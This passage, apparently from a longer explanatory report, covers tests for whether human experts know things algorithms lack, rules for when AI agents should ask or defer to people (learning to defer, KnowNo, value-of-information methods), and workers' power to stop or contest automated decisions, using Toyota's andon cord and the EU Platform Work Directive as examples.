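H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, which means that P(Y | X, Ŷ) = P(Y | X)

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". If past records make this assumption very unlikely, the expert's predictions must contain information about Y that is not in X.

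For that to happen, U has to affect both the outcome and the prediction. If a driver knows that a customer works nights but ignores it when she makes her predictions, the test will not detect that knowledge. It also will not detect an influence on an expert's predictions that is irrelevant to the outcome. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost, a result that was not in the case files and had no bearing on the cases.

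### Swapping the predictions

The procedure has five steps.

1. Pair up past cases that have the same X, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Count the errors in the expert's real predictions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and work out how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

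If the expert uses only X, the two predictions in a pair could just as easily have been the other way round, so swapping them should make no difference on average. The share from step 5 is roughly the p-value, the chance that an expert with no private information would have done at least this well. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, about 0.001.

Suppose a driver has ten stops, grouped in pairs so that the company's software has identical information about the two stops in each pair. Before she sets out, she predicts whether someone will be home at each stop.

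| Pair | First stop: predicted, actual | Second stop: predicted, actual | Errors | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | home, home | out, out | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | out, out | home, home | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | home, home | out, out | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | out, out | home, home | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | home, home | home, out | 1 | 1 |

Swapping pair 5 changes nothing, because she made the same prediction for both stops. The other four pairs give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely arrangements, and only the real one has as few as one error. The p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. Researchers usually want less than 0.05, so even a driver who is right in every pair that counts has not quite made her case. One more such pair would bring the p-value down to 1/32, or 0.031. If she had got pair 4 the wrong way round, five of the 16 arrangements would do at least as well as hers, and the p-value would be 0.31. (Alur and colleagues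 settle ties by the toss of a coin, which gives lower p-values on average. Counting every tie is stricter.)

A real log needs many more pairs. In simulations where every pair had one outcome of each kind, 150 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting an expert who judged 60% of them correctly. With 25 pairs, the expert had to judge about 75% correctly for the same chance of detection.

### Emergency doctors and a risk score

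Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. An emergency doctor decided whether to admit each patient. Hospitals have a standard formula for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

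The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or come back with more bleeding within 30 days of going home. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Patients without one who went home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
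| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was more accurate than the doctors at either threshold. But the doctors were clearly trying not to send a dangerous case home, and the most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had a bad outcome.

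The researchers formed 1,808 pairs of patients, most of them identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 66 pairs and removed errors in four (p < 0.001). Among the 1,000 closest pairs, all of them exact matches, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in two. Coin tosses would produce a split that lopsided less than once in ten billion tries.

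So the doctors very probably used something that the nine facts leave out. One candidate is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. A doctor can ask about this, but some hospitals' records will also list the patient's medicines, and a better program could read them there. The test only shows whether experts use information beyond the particular set of facts the program was given, so sometimes the right response to a positive result is to add a field to the database.

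Admission may also have produced some of the outcomes it was supposed to predict. Urgent treatment counts as a bad outcome, and an admitted patient may receive it even if a patient with the same bleed recovers at home and is counted as fine. Alur and colleagues answer that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment, and that they could see which discharged patients came back. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, especially since they could see only returns to the same hospital group.

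### Less accurate and better informed

The doctors made more mistakes than the score but still had information that it lacked. In a simpler example, 100 stops look identical to a delivery program, and someone is home at 80 of them. The program predicts "home" every time and is right 80% of the time. A driver predicts "out" for 40 stops, and 18 of those customers are out. Of the 60 customers she expects to be home, two are out. She is right 76 times (18 + 58), fewer than the program, but the 40 stops she picked include 18 of the 20 where the customer is out.

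But 45% of the customers she flagged were out, compared with 3% of the others. If the company phones her 40 customers before the van leaves, it reaches 18 of the 20 who would have missed their parcels. The program does not help the company choose whom to phone. Her knowledge would not improve the yes-or-no forecast, because even a flagged customer is more likely to be home than out. It is still valuable because phoning a customer costs much less than a failed delivery.

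Alur and colleagues simulated a similar case. Their expert had twice the algorithm's average squared error (2.67 against 1.33), but the test still detected the expert's extra information in 94% of the simulated datasets. A company that compared only accuracy would have replaced this expert and lost the information.

An expert who knows something the system does not shouldn't necessarily have the last word. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people with an algorithm's help. The people with help did best in only 16 of the articles.

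### From predictions to actions: college advising

Most workers who override a system act as well as predict, and their actions can change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to this situation, using data from Georgia State University. In 2016 the university randomly assigned some new students to specially trained advisers, who used software that flagged students at risk. After six years, the graduation rate among students assigned to these advisers was 7% higher than in the control group.

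Schechtman and colleagues wanted to know whether the advisers used information the software lacked. One adviser, for example, learned that a student had a health condition that made walking difficult, and planned a timetable with classrooms close together. The advisers logged each meeting by ticking any of 20 actions, such as telling a student to correct a course schedule. After cleaning, the data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

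The researchers replaced the prediction Ŷ with the action A and tested whether A and Y were independent given X. They paired students who had looked alike when they enrolled, swapped the advisers' actions within pairs, and compared the actions with the students' outcomes. They ran every test in both directions because good advisers often help students who are in trouble, and those students may still do worse than average. A test for good outcomes alone would miss this.

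| Action | Outcome it predicted in the same or next term | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on a degree plan | Higher chance of a grade average of at least 3.5 | 0.040 |
| Told the student to make an appointment | Lower chance of the same | 0.040 |
| Told the student to correct a schedule | Lower chance of the same | 0.050 |
| Warned about progress towards the degree | Lower chance of the same | 0.050 |
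| Recommended a schedule | Higher chance of staying enrolled | 0.040 |

The other 15 actions showed no significant link, and nothing the advisers did in the first year predicted which students would still be enrolled, or have graduated, after four years. The five actions in the table made up 5,615 of the 8,385 that advisers logged, so Schechtman and colleagues describe two-thirds of the actions as potentially "expertly targeted". That is a high estimate, because it counts every use of an action that passed the test, and advisers routinely recommended a schedule to most students.

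The researchers also prove that such records alone can never settle the question, because exactly the same data can arise in two ways. The adviser may pick the students whom an action will help, or may pick at random while the action helps some students. The original trial doesn't resolve this, because it randomly assigned students to the programme rather than to particular actions.

So they read the advisers' notes. Advisers usually told students to make an appointment because the students had missed one or never booked, which supports the idea that advisers were responding to hidden trouble. The notes also suggest a less flattering explanation for the link between schedules and staying enrolled. Some students had asked for a schedule, and a student who asks about next term's courses probably already plans to come back.

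The choice of X weakens the result further. The pairs matched students on what the university knew at enrolment, such as school grades and test scores, but not on their college grades from earlier terms. An adviser who read a bad transcript and warned the student would appear to have private information, even though any program with access to the transcript could have issued the same warning.

### Running the test on a company's overrides

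A company that wants to test its own staff needs to record the data the system had at the time of each decision, the system's recommendation, the worker's judgement and the outcome. The log has to include the times when the worker left the recommendation unchanged, since there is nothing to swap if it contains only overrides. Asking for a short reason also helps, as the notes from Georgia State show, but people fill in forms unevenly. One adviser there only ever ticked ten of the 20 boxes, even when the notes described other actions.

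The hardest part is finding an outcome that the override does not change. Suppose a shop manager cuts an order from 40 units to ten, and the shop sells ten. In the log, the manager looks right, even if 30 more customers found the shelf empty. McLaughlin and Spiess express the general problem with two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the worker takes the action and Y(0) if not. The records contain only one of them, and the worker's private information affects both the choice and the result.

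One way around this is to log a prediction separately from the override, and to compare it with something the override can't affect.

| Decision | Prediction to log | Outcome to use | Outcome to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | This street will be slow after three o'clock | Travel times of all vans on the street | Whether the driver's changed route finished early |
| Stock order | Demand will be below the forecast | Sales while the shop has plenty of stock | Sales after the manager has cut the order |
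| Shift | Saturday will be busier than the forecast | People counted at the door | Sales, which extra staff may raise |

The company can also ignore a random share of overrides and see what happens, as the car-parts retailer did in its 2020 experiment. This is reasonable when the decision concerns a box of brake pads, but not when ignoring the override could endanger someone, such as when a driver reports that a street is flooded.

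A negative result can also be misleading. If staff have to justify every override, as the workers under managerial AI did, they may follow recommendations they know are wrong. The log would then contain little of what they know, and the test would come out negative.

The log may also have to be long. In the hospital data, only 70 of the 1,808 pairs affected the result, because in the rest the doctors made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome. At that rate, a company would need about 7,700 decisions to get 150 useful pairs.

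### Finding matches, and finding the right cases

Exact matches are rare even with simple data. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the emergency patients by the nine facts in the score and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people.

Looser matching can make the test detect private knowledge that staff don't have. If a company pairs a parcel going 2 km with one going 9 km, the driver may correctly predict that the second will be late, but anyone could predict that from the distances alone. In a 2023 simulation with 500 cases described by three continuous measurements, the researchers forced every case into a pair. The test then found private information in every run, although the simulated expert had none.

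Matching is harder still for an AI agent like Mona, whose inputs (X) include emails and chat messages that never repeat exactly. A company could instead pair cases in which the agent made the same forecast with the same confidence. Alur and colleagues did something similar in 2023 by pairing patients with equal risk scores, and the pairs split 71 to 5 in the doctors' favour. Pairing cases this way answers only the easier question of whether the worker adds anything to this agent's forecasts, because a better agent might find the same information in the messages it already has.

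Even a clear positive result shows only that the staff's judgements contain extra information on average, not whether a manager should accept a particular override. Testing each kind of case separately wouldn't reliably settle that, because with 669 groups and a threshold of 5%, about 33 would pass by luck.

The 2024 study therefore used seven broader groups, each made up of patients whom no simple decision tree could usefully tell apart. The doctors' decisions still carried information within groups, most of all in one mid-risk group. Across all the patients held back for checking, however, adding the doctors' decisions to the forecast reduced the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance. Alur (2023), summarizing *Auditing for Human Expertise*, wrote that accurate triage "still requires expert physician input". On this evidence, that claim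 is too strong for the average patient, but it may hold for some groups, and those are where it would make most sense for an algorithm to defer to doctors.

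## Rules for when an agent should ask or hand over a decision

Suppose a delivery company's AI agent sends a van to the same loading bay every working day. On average, a street market closes the bay one day in twenty. The worker at the bay knows which days those are, but the agent can't tell them from any other day. A wasted trip costs 400, and interrupting the worker with a question costs 10. Researchers in decision theory, machine learning and robotics have worked out rules for when a system should ask for help or defer to a person. This example shows how those rules apply when the system lacks a local fact.

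### Weighing a question against a mistake

Let *p* be the agent's confidence that its plan will work, *L* the loss if it fails and *c* the cost of asking. Going ahead without asking loses (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. If an answer always prevents the mistake, asking costs only *c*. The agent should therefore ask when:

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

At the loading bay, the threshold is 1 − 10/400 = 97.5%. The agent is 95% confident, which matches how often the trip succeeds, so it should ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold costs less on average, provided the confidence is calibrated. If the agent were overconfident by three points, at 98%, it would never ask.

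The person may also be wrong. Shaikh's *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies agents that can pass a task to a stronger but fallible helper. If the helper is right with probability *q*, the threshold falls to *q* − *c*/*L*, leaving aside the cost of finishing the work. A worker who is right on 97% of days lowers the threshold to 94.5%, so the agent should rely on its own judgment, which is 95% likely to be right.

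A confidence threshold ignores whether the answer could change the plan. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead use a calculation from the 1960s:

value of a question = average value of the best plan once the answer is known − value of the best plan now

The agent asks when the answer would save more, on average, than the question costs. If the van can go to another customer first at no extra cost, knowing about the market saves an average of 0.05 × 400 = 20 a day, which is more than the question's cost of 10. If the van has to drive past the bay anyway, the answer saves nothing, even though the agent's confidence is still 95%. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies similar reasoning, based on expected regret, to people's choices between acting and asking.

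### Learning to defer

A company may not know how reliable its workers are on each kind of case. Learning to defer is a way of training a system to find this out from past decisions. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the method. For each past case, let *s* be 1 if the system passes the case to a person and 0 if it decides by itself. Training looks for the predictions and the values of *s* that make this total as small as possible:

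total loss = Σ [(1 − *s*) × system's loss + *s* × (person's loss + γ)], summed over all cases

Here γ is a fixed penalty for using the person's time. An older method, rejection learning, applies the same penalty to every case it passes on, as if the person were equally good at all of them. When the sum also includes the person's loss, the system can learn to keep a case that is hard for it if the person would do even worse.

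Madras and colleagues tested this on records of American defendants, predicting who would reoffend. They simulated the human decision-maker with a second program that had one fact the system lacked. In one test they reversed 30% of the second program's decisions about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the system. The best combination of the two still beat either alone, because the system learned to hand over more of the older defendants' cases.

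Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when every mistake costs the same and deferring is free. The system should defer when:

highest P(Y = y | X), over all answers y ≤ P(person is right | X)

They also showed why it helps to train the predictions and the deferrals together. Suppose drivers are excellent at planning city-centre stops. A small model that learns to leave those stops to the drivers can devote all its capacity to the suburbs. If it first learns to plan every stop and only then learns when to defer, it may end up mediocre in both areas.

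Both sides of the rule depend on X, the information the system has. Madras and colleagues' system could use the defendants' ages to work out where the simulated person was reliable. At the loading bay, X is the same every day, so the system can't learn to defer only on market days. The worker is right every day and the agent on 95% of days, so the system learns to defer every day, or never if γ is high enough. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge the general problem that it is hard to know when to defer without access to the expert's extra information.

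### KnowNo: asking when several actions look plausible

A robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" and sees a metal bowl and a plastic one should ask which bowl to use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for such cases, called KnowNo. A language model proposes up to four actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores each option. KnowNo keeps the options whose scores pass a threshold, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

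The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen frequency. Suppose there are nine past cases, and the model gave the correct action these scores:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10

If the robot is allowed to fail in 20% of cases, the threshold is the eighth score from the top, 0.35. A new case from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions around these nine scores, and in eight of them the correct action scores above 0.35, so the set will contain the correct action at least 80% of the time. If the plastic bowl scores 0.50 and the metal one 0.40, both pass the threshold, so the robot asks. If putting an apple in the drawer scores 0.90 and everything else scores below 0.35, it acts.

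With *N* past cases and an allowed failure rate ε, the threshold is the score at position (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. The model's scores do not need to be calibrated, but poor scores produce larger sets, so the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the promised success rate would hold for 99% of the samples of past cases they might have drawn.

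The promise applies only if new situations come from the same distribution as the past ones, the person gives correct help, the text input describes all the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. The success rate is an average over all situations, so the robot may do much worse in a particular kitchen.

Ren and colleagues tried KnowNo on two real robots, one sorting toy food on a table and one working in an office kitchen.

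| | Toy food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Plans that were correct | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed | 74% | 76% |
| Decisions on which the robot got help | 58% | 67% |
| Tasks completed without any help | 38% | 51% |

The plans met both targets, but in the kitchen the robot often failed to carry out a correct plan. A simpler method that added up the model's scores asked for help on 72% of decisions with the toy food and 81% in the kitchen. KnowNo asked fewer questions than that method, but it still asked at least one question in 92% of the toy-food trials. The researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary workplace might need to ask fewer questions.

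KnowNo would treat every day at the loading bay alike. Suppose the model gives "go to the bay" a score of 0.95 and "go elsewhere first" 0.05. With plenty of past cases and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.95. Only the first option passes, so the agent never asks. If the company allows only 3% of trips to fail, the threshold drops to 0.05, both options pass and the agent asks every day. The guarantee holds in both cases, but in the first the agent wastes a trip on every market day.

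More recent studies examine what happens when conditions change. *INSIGHT* (2025), which compares ways for robots to trigger help, notes that conformal guarantees formally hold only when the robot faces the same kinds of situations as in the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proposes corrections for changes in the mix of cases, such as a company taking on more customers near street markets. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models and found that compressing a model or changing how randomly it picks words could make the guarantee misleading, even if the tasks stayed the same. A company that switches to a cheaper version of its agent should therefore recalibrate it.

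### What newer work adds for language-model agents

A language-model agent rarely has a fixed list of answers or years of labelled decisions, so recent methods have the model supply the possibilities and their probabilities. Dong and colleagues' agent lists the possible replies to each question, estimates how each reply would change its choice, and asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. In one series, it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties, though it still beat the second best. At the highest penalty, it would have done better to ask nothing.

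*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected by the user without having asked. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall. In a simulated kitchen where users could not make such corrections, it satisfied 56% to 59% of their hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a method that always asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users.

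Both methods depend on the model thinking of the relevant possibilities. In question-answering tests, REVOIR worked with five guesses at a time about what the user meant. If none of an agent's guesses about the loading bay involves a closure, it will calculate that asking about one is worth nothing. More thinking time may not help. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when given more time, apparently because they used it to improve their answers.

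DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how cautious eight models were by default. They had each model predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. The model then chose between using its prediction and escalating. GPT-5-mini became more likely to use its prediction than to escalate once the rule's accuracy reached about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold, so a company that replaces one model with another may get a very different number of escalations.

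The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. With this information and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. A small Qwen model barely improved with the ratio alone (62% to 64%), but reached 79% when it also reasoned at length. After training on worked examples of the calculation, the Qwen model made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. The prompt still stated the accuracy, however, and when the researchers removed that figure, the trained model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

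Shaikh's analysis also treats calibration as the main difficulty, because an agent that is confidently wrong never seeks help. In his test, having a small coding model hand hard problems to a larger one worked better than checking finished answers at the same cost. A larger model can help with difficult code, but it knows no more about the street market than the smaller one.

### Twenty days at the loading bay

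The table shows what three arrangements cost over twenty days with one market day.

| Arrangement | Wasted trips | Questions or messages | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never asks | 1 | 0 | 400 |
| The agent asks every day | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| The worker speaks up on the market day | 0 | 1 | 10 |

If the agent chooses when to ask about the day's trip, its best option is to ask every day. The third arrangement is far cheaper because the person who knows about the market chooses when to speak.

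This arrangement works only if the worker can see the plan before the van leaves. If a screen at the bay already shows the day's deliveries, checking them costs almost nothing. But if she has to stop work and open an app each morning, and this costs as much as answering a question, the total is 20 × 10 + 10 = 210, slightly more than asking daily. The arrangement costs less than asking daily only if checking the plan costs less than 9.50 a day.

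The worker also has to notice the problem and report it. If she does so on a share *r* of market days, the expected cost is:

400 × (1 − *r*) + 10 × *r* = 400 − 390 × *r*

This is below 200 only if *r* is above 51%. She may be off sick, or she may assume that the company already knows about the market. Her message must also reach something that can stop the van, and workers often lack that power, as the next section describes.

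Daily questions have a similar weakness. A worker who has truthfully answered "yes, it's open" nineteen times may give the same answer on the twentieth morning without thinking. If she answers correctly on a share *a* of market days, asking every day costs 200 + 400 × (1 − *a*). If *a* is below 50%, never asking would cost the company less.

REVOIR's calculation would favour sending the worker the plan and waiting for an objection, because it would put the expected burden of her messages at 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 a day, compared with 10 for a question. But in the question-answering tests, a user could correct a bad answer after seeing it and lose little, whereas a correction that arrives after the van has left saves nothing.

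It could be better still for the agent to ask why trips to this bay sometimes fail. If its 95% confidence is right, it has probably seen some failures. If the market has fixed dates, one conversation would be enough to put them all in the calendar. Suppose that conversation costs 30 and the answer saves 20 a day. It would save 400 over twenty days, but a rule that considers only today's trip would reject it. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, which its designers list as a limitation. If the organisers announce each market at short notice, however, the agent still needs the worker.

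### Two proposals from 2026

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a broader framework for delegation between people and AI agents. It describes each task by eleven features, including how much is at stake, how uncertain the outcome is and whether anyone can undo the result. An agent with a good record can do routine work under standing permissions. For high-stakes work, it gets access only for the task at hand and may need a person's approval. If a reversible task fails, the system can reassign it automatically. If an irreversible and critical task fails, the system must stop or escalate to a person.

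The framework recommends letting tasks with low stakes or low uncertainty run without interruption, and a routine van trip to the loading bay with a 95% chance of success could qualify on both counts. It also calls for continuous monitoring and for finding the causes of failures, which might eventually reveal the market. Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds and report no experiment, so it is unclear how many wasted trips this would take.

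Marx and colleagues propose that a system reduce its own authority when it finds a gap in its knowledge. It should check for gaps in its knowledge of what has happened, what things are and how they relate, what will probably happen next, the rules it must follow and the steps for doing the job. Whoever allocates authority, a person or another AI system, then considers whether the task is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. Depending on the answers, the system decides, a person decides or they share the work.

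Two problems observed in manufacturing companies illustrate the proposal. In paint inspection, the system normally decides, but a person checks its work when a new car part arrives. Choosing a site for a factory is rare and hard to reverse, so the system might screen locations and challenge people's reasoning, but it should not run the whole process. Neither example tests whether a system can recognise its own gaps.

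The loading bay would be a hard test for the self-check. The trip is routine, the goal is clear and the agent has a long history of deliveries, so the check would probably find nothing missing. The agent could find the gap only if it treated the unexplained failures as a sign of missing knowledge. A useful trial would hide such facts from a system, as Ask2Decide does, and compare the self-check with a plain confidence threshold.

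Both proposals also suggest occasionally giving people work that a machine could do, to preserve their skills. This could also reveal local knowledge if the agent compared the worker's plan with its own. But if the worker planned one randomly chosen day in twenty, she would plan a market day only once every 400 days on average. Until then, the agent would learn about the market only if she happened to mention it.

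### Too many questions

An agent can ask too many questions even when each one is worth asking. If it serves thirty such bays and one shift leader answers for all of them, every question passes the test, and the shift leader gets thirty a day. The thirtieth interruption is probably more disruptive than the first and probably gets a less careful answer. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. In REVOIR's question-answering tests, messages are penalized only beyond a word limit, which discourages long questions but doesn't account for how tired the person is.

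Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start approving them out of habit. They propose asking for a person's attention only when uncertainty is high or something unexpected happens. This would spare the shift leader many pointless questions, but it wouldn't prompt the agent to ask about market days, which look normal to it.

Combining questions may work better. If the agent lists all thirty bays in one morning message and asks which are closed, it interrupts the shift leader only once. She also gets a chance to notice a problem at a bay the agent was confident about. The list has to be short enough that she reads to the end.

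### Whom to ask

The basic rule assumes that the person asked knows the answer. If the agent has a choice of people, it can compare them by:

chance that the person knows × value of the answer − cost of asking that person

Suppose asking a dispatcher costs 5, but the dispatcher has only a 20% chance of knowing about the market. If the answer is worth 20, asking the dispatcher loses 1 on average (0.2 × 20 − 5), while asking the worker at the bay gains 10. The cheapest or most senior person to ask may therefore be the wrong one. This calculation also assumes that people who don't know will say so.

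*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends learning to defer to systems that choose among several experts. Such systems need examples of how well each expert performs, which a company won't have for someone who started last week. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people often make similar mistakes. Pooling makes sense for skills most workers share, but it would hide what only the worker at a particular bay knows.

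Tomašev and colleagues discuss registries that list the skills and past work of agents and people, but doubt that these would scale. They prefer open markets in which agents and people bid for tasks. A registry or a market could help an agent find a licensed forklift driver, but would not easily identify the person who walks past the market stalls on the way to work, because she has no reason to list that as a skill. An agent could instead record who explained each past failure and ask that person first when something next goes wrong at the same place.

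## Workers' power to stop or contest a system's decisions

A worker who knows that a loading bay is closed can prevent a wasted trip only if her message stops the van. Louisville's bus drivers warned officials before the schools opened but had no power to delay the launch. Any worker on Toyota's assembly line can stop it by pulling a cord. European law instead lets people who work through apps demand reasons and a review after software has made a decision about them.

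### What happens when a worker pulls the cord

Toyota calls the signal *andon*, after a Japanese paper lantern. Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor who has studied the company for decades, describes the procedure in *The Toyota Way* (2004).

1. A worker notices a problem, such as a bolt that won't tighten, and pulls the cord. Some plants now have a button instead.
2. A light comes on above the station and a tune plays, but the line keeps moving.
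3. The team leader, who looks after a handful of workers, walks over. If the line makes a car a minute, the leader has perhaps 15 to 30 seconds before the car reaches the end of the station.
4. If the leader solves the problem in that time, or decides that it can wait, the leader cancels the alarm and the line never stops.
5. Otherwise that section of the line stops. The next section can carry on for seven to ten minutes, because a few cars are always waiting between the two.

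Afterwards the team looks for the cause. Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's production system, advised asking "why" five times. In his best-known example, a machine stops because an overload has blown a fuse. The overload occurred because a bearing had too little oil. The oil pump was drawing badly because its shaft was worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal scraps. A new fuse restarts the machine, but a strainer is needed to prevent the same breakdown. Similarly, workers can order stock by hand to refill an empty shelf, but someone must correct the faulty stock record to keep the same error from emptying it again.

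A worker who pulls the cord doesn't have to explain the fault or know how to fix it, so she can act on tacit knowledge, such as a feeling that a door is closing oddly.

It also makes sense to pull the cord on weak evidence, because most pulls cost little. Suppose a missed fault costs 2,000 and stopping the line costs 1,000. If every pull stopped the line, a worker should pull only when the chance of a fault is above 50%. If the leader resolves nine in ten pulls before the line stops, a pull costs about 100 on average, and the threshold falls to 5%.

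### Why workers leave the cord alone

In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a closed GM plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called NUMMI, and rehired much of the plant's old workforce. John Shook, who worked for Toyota on the project, recalled in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2010 GM managers' surprise that Toyota meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota's people replied that the workers would be obliged to stop it.

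The plant soon built good cars. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos counted 45 assembly defects per 100 cars at both NUMMI and a Toyota plant in Japan, compared with 135 at a GM plant in Massachusetts. This quality can't be credited to the cord alone, because Toyota also brought in small teams, its own car design and a promise to use layoffs only as a last resort. But the promise probably made workers more willing to pull the cord, since they had less reason to fear losing their jobs if they stopped the line.

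Other carmakers installed the cord, but their workers used it much less. In 2007 the BBC's Steve Schifferes reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it about 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. He attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. He did not adjust for the size of the plants or the number of faults, but neither is likely to explain a thousandfold difference.

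Studies of other workplaces also suggest that workers may keep quiet about problems. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as complainers, and some thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample was too small to show how common silence is. In a 1996 study of hospital drug errors, Amy Edmondson found that units with better leadership reported more errors, probably because nurses there felt safer admitting them. If drivers at a depot never complain about an AI agent's plans, the plans may be good, or the drivers may be afraid to object.

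On work apps, objecting can cost people money. In Human Rights Watch's research in a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A driver who turns down a ride may know something about the street or the passenger, but the app's records may show only a refusal. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders, because its system reduced their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

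### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, sets rules for companies that organise paid work through an app or website at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It covers ride-hailing and food delivery, for example. It would generally not cover a supermarket that schedules its own cashiers with software or a school district with a routing program.

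Most of the rules on algorithmic management protect freelancers as well as employees, but the rights to consultation and to health and safety measures cover only employees and people the law treats as employees. That matters because many platforms call their workers self-employed. The directive makes this label easier to challenge. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise.

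| Right | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| To know which decisions a system makes or supports, and which data count most | Everyone who works through the platform | By the first working day, before changes that affect working conditions, and on request |
| To be consulted about new systems and substantial changes | Employees' representatives | While the platform is considering them |
| To take part in evaluating the effects of automated decisions | Employees' representatives | At least every two years |
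| To get written reasons for a suspension, a refused payment or a similar decision | Nearly everyone who works through the platform | No later than the day it takes effect |
| To have a decision reviewed | The same people | Written reply within two weeks of the request |

A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, or to end a contract. Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the training and authority to override automated decisions, and protect them from punishment for doing so. Without that protection, people who fear for their own jobs will hesitate to intervene.

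If a decision has violated a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. Read literally, this deadline can pass before the platform has to answer a complaint. A courier who asks for a review ten days after a suspension may have to wait until day 24 for the answer, although the platform should have corrected a wrongful suspension by day 14. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. This duty is the closest the review procedure comes to Toyota's search for causes, but it applies only when a decision has violated someone's rights, which a foolish route may not do.

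### What a human reviewer can see

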